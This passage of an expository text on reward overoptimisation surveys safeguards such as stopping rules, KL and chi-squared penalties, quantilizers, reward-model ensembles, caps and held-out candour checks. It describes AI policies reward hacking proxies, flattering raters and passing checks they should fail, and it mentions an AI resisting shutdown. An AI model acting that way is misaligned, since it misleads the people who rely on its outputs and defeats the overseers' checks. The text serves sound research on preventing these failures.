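Neth proposes a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best available proxy, optimises it, and stops if true utility starts to fall. The designer then looks for a better proxy and repeats the process. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or why.

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, a world at (3, 3) has some spare resources. Suppose the optimiser uses these before it takes any from beauty. Happiness rises to 3.58 and utility to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. Beyond that point beauty falls faster than happiness rises, so under the rule the optimiser stops. Continuing would reduce utility to 4.25. But a late warning can come after the whole gain is lost, since by the time happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and utility is back at its starting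 value of 6.

The rule does not guarantee any improvement, because utility may fall from the first step. Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may take time to appear, that utility may fall for unrelated reasons, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Candour is a further difficulty, because people who enjoy flattery may report that the assistant is getting better.

### The KL penalty and rare, very high scores

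A developer who can't hold candour constant can still use a KL penalty to keep the whole policy close to the reference model. The hope is that a small change in the policy can do only limited damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty gives no such protection for some kinds of proxy error.

In one analysis, the proxy equals true utility plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily small.

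To see why, suppose the chance of the reference model's response scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference model except that it produces very high-scoring responses more often.

| | Responses scoring above 1,000 | Responses scoring above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the reference model | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Chance under the new policy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
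| Rise in average proxy score | at least about 10 | at least about 10 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability of a high-scoring response multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. The higher the scores, the less often the policy needs to produce such responses, and the logarithm grows too slowly to keep the divergence from falling. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10. When the high scores come from errors, the new policy gets more reward without giving better responses, since at least 99 per cent of its responses are the same as before.

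Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

They tested the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text and on responses from a chat model. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are several years old, so neither result is strong evidence about current reward models.

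Light tails also fail to protect the designer if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though open reward models seem to be light-tailed. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and noisy but unbiased for the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to responses in the noisy range with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, average quality tends to 1, the top of that range. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but either way stricter selection stops helping.

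The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules them out, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward has an upper and a lower limit. Once a loss brings the reward to its lower limit, the agent has no reason to avoid a larger loss.

### Stopping before any loss is possible

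*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be but does not require observing the true reward.

The argument is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. We can therefore treat these frequencies as a point, a reward function as a direction, and training as a path through the set of possible points, which has flat faces. The path follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then turns and runs along it. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

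Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. Once the walk has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, true reward could be falling. The designer should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction

For θ = 30°, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate.

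Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule has to stop as soon as any reward function within θ could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. The rule makes sense mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than the lost reward.

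A designer who underestimates θ loses the guarantee. Estimating θ well may require expert judgements of true reward, at least for a sample of behaviour. The method also requires estimating how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is resource-intensive in a large environment.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A proxy can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome when a system maximises it. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The proxy matches these values for the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash, so the agent chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, there is always a proxy with only one such error that leads to the worst state. They therefore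 recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to utility maximisers. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, announced the work in *New paper* (2015) with the example of a maximiser that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as the responses of an existing model. It ranks the actions by their proxy scores and samples at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

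Suppose ten two-way railway switches give 1,024 possible settings, and the reference distribution is uniform over them. One setting causes a crash, and the proxy gives it the highest score. A maximiser always picks that setting. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 102 or so highest-scoring settings, so it causes a crash about 1 per cent of the time.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was. This limit applies to each action, while a limit on the KL divergence applies only to an average. In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy made one-in-a-billion responses ten million times as likely at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make them at most ten times as likely, even though its KL divergence is higher,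 at ln 10, or about 2.3.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains a rotten one. The protection disappears when the flaw is common, so quantilizers are better suited to preventing rare disasters than to preserving candour. With only two switches, a uniformly random choice crashes a quarter of the time, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 always crashes. If 20 per cent of a reference model's answers are flattering and raters like them best, every answer in the top 10 per cent may be flattering.

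The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten decisions, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, reducing q to select ever higher scores eventually brings true utility back to the reference average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open when an agent could adjust this kind of threshold itself as it learned.

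### Several proxies for one objective

If one reward model has errors that training can exploit, a developer can train several for the same objective and use the lowest score. The hope is that a response that fools one model will not fool them all. Suppose three helpfulness models score three answers as follows:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
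| Sound | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Fools two models | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Flattering | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Ranking answers by their lowest score across the three models puts the sound answer ahead of the one that two models wrongly score highly, while ranking by the average does not. Neither rule helps against flattery, because all three models learned to reward it from the same raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied groups of reward models in the same gold-model set-up as Gao and colleagues. In 2026 Neth objected that even a set of proxies can miss a feature that matters. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

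A related approach considers every reward function that might be correct. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimisation to uncertainty about responses unlike those in the training data, and looks for the best policy under an adversarially chosen reward model. Karwowski and colleagues work out the case where the true reward may be any function within an angle θ of the proxy. The best policy for the worst case maximises

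movement in the proxy's direction − tan θ × movement at right angles to it

Movement at right angles to the proxy reward doesn't change it but might reduce the true reward. The penalty on this movement rises from 0 at θ = 0° to 1 at 45° and 5.7 at 80°.

Developers can also limit how much of each proxy the policy can earn. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023, using several rule-based rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model. The researchers first train without a KL penalty and compare the results with a gold model to find the *proxy point*, the proxy score beyond which quality stops improving. They then train a policy to reach that score and stay as close as possible to the reference model, using a Lagrange multiplier as in constrained training.

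Caps can change which of the three assistants is chosen. Suppose every answer gets its policy's average scores, and no answer earns anything for helpfulness or harmlessness above 0.60. A and C then earn 0.90 each, and B earns 1.15. The designer gets the most candid assistant, but only because B also happens to be balanced on the measured objectives. If the caps apply to each policy's averages instead, the coin toss between A and C earns 1.20, which is more than B earns, but it has only half of B's candour.

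Setting a cap also requires knowing where quality peaks, so someone has to measure quality at least once. If that measurement ignores candour, candour may decline before the cap takes effect. A cap chosen by training on one proxy may also be wrong once training includes others.

### Proxies that correlate only under the reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy does.

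In a traffic simulation, the designer wants shorter journeys and rewards average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speed goes with shorter journeys. But the trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves faster while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a proxy can still be safe if the policy stays close enough to the reference. They measure closeness by the χ² divergence, which is the new policy's average of (its probability ÷ the reference's probability) − 1. If we count both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

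gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

The proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with true reward under the reference policy. Changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², which adds at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy. Any gain beyond that must come from true reward. For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

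The χ² divergence penalizes making rare behaviour common much more heavily than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, as the exploit moved to higher scores, KL fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, while χ² rose from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation, as well as which actions it takes there. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, if one policy gives slightly less insulin than the other at each step, their actions stay similar but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range.

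The March 2025 version of the paper reports the following true rewards, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. For chat, a large reward model stands in for true reward, and both penalties apply to responses.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
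| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy did damage in every task. The usual KL penalty prevented most of it but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic task and none in glucose control. In the chat task, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between training runs.

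These results make all the penalties look more effective than they would be in practice, because each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward can't choose the strength this way or calculate r, which the theorem needs. A proxy can also have a high overall correlation with true reward while ignoring an objective such as candour, if it tracks helpfulness closely enough.

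### Checks kept out of the reward

Most of these safeguards need at least an occasional look at what the designer really wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the final system with human judgements that training has not used, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. A developer who pays for such a test of candour can keep it out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop:

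1. Before training, write prompts that tempt the model to flatter, and choose judges who played no part in producing the reward.
2. Divide the prompts into a monitoring set and a sealed set, and fix the largest acceptable fall in candour.
3. Save the policy at regular intervals and score its answers to the monitoring set.
4. Stop when candour has been below its best level by more than the acceptable amount at two checks in a row.
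5. Return to the best saved policy that also meets the other requirements, and test it once on the sealed set.
6. If it fails, change the reward and start again with a new sealed set.

The number of prompts limits how small a fall the developer can detect. If about 70 per cent of answers to 400 prompts are candid, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for one policy and 3.2 for the difference between two, if their errors are independent. A fall of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. A rule like this could have stopped the medical policy's training in *Rubric Dropout* before the policy declined as far as it did.

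The judges must also be able to recognise the fault. Gao and colleagues note that their gold-model experiments leave out one source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels people give and what they intend. If the judges enjoy flattery as much as the original raters did, they will reward the same mistake. Asking them whether specific claims are true may help more than asking which answer they prefer.

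### Why a check loses value

Choosing a policy by its score on a check biases that score upward. Suppose 20 saved policies are equally candid and their measured scores differ only by independent random errors. The highest score is then, on average, 1.9 standard errors too high, which is more than 4 points with 400 prompts. The sealed set corrects for this only if the developer uses it once. A developer who keeps changing the reward until the policy passes is also optimising against the sealed set, though more slowly.

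Adding the check to the reward is worse, because training can then search directly for answers that pass it when they shouldn't. GPT-4o's user trial had this weakness.

A check can become misleading even without selection. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which an answer must meet two conditions to succeed. In its example with school mathematics problems, the answer must be correct and appear in a box. A separate verifier scores only the box. Developers might test this verifier by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random successful answer above a random failed one.

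Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 per cent and the share of fully successful ones from 30 to 65 per cent. The verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, hardly better than guessing, although it still distinguished successful answers from unboxed ones with 99.5 per cent accuracy. After training, nearly all the remaining failures were boxed but wrong, and a verifier that detects boxes would not be expected to score those lower than successful answers.

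If q is now the share of failures that do meet the verifier's condition, then

AUC = (1 − q) × AUC against failures of that condition + q × AUC against the other failures

A perfect verifier scores 1 on the first comparison and 0.5 on the second, so its AUC is 1 − q/2, which approaches 0.5 as the policy improves. A worse verifier can have a higher AUC if its scores also carry some information about the other condition. In a second task, a learned verifier scored 0.966 and 0.519 on the two comparisons, so its AUC is higher than a perfect verifier's once q exceeds 0.034 ÷ (0.034 + 0.019), or about 0.64. At the observed q of 0.97, the learned verifier's AUC was 0.532 and the perfect one's was 0.515.

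Retraining the verifier on new answers from the current policy in response to the falling score can do harm, because few of those answers contain the fault the verifier is supposed to catch. On a benchmark of electrocardiogram tasks, retraining on overall success made the verifier worse at judging answers from outside the current policy and increased violations in every comparison. Even correct labels for the condition the verifier checks cannot replace examples that the policy no longer produces.

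Cieślak and Łubiński prevented the damage in their experiments by testing each verifier on failures of its own condition and keeping such failures in its training data. To apply this to candour, the developer would store flattering answers from early versions of the model and regularly confirm that the candour verifier still catches them. The stored answers include only kinds of flattery that someone has already recognised, so the developer also needs people to look for new ones.
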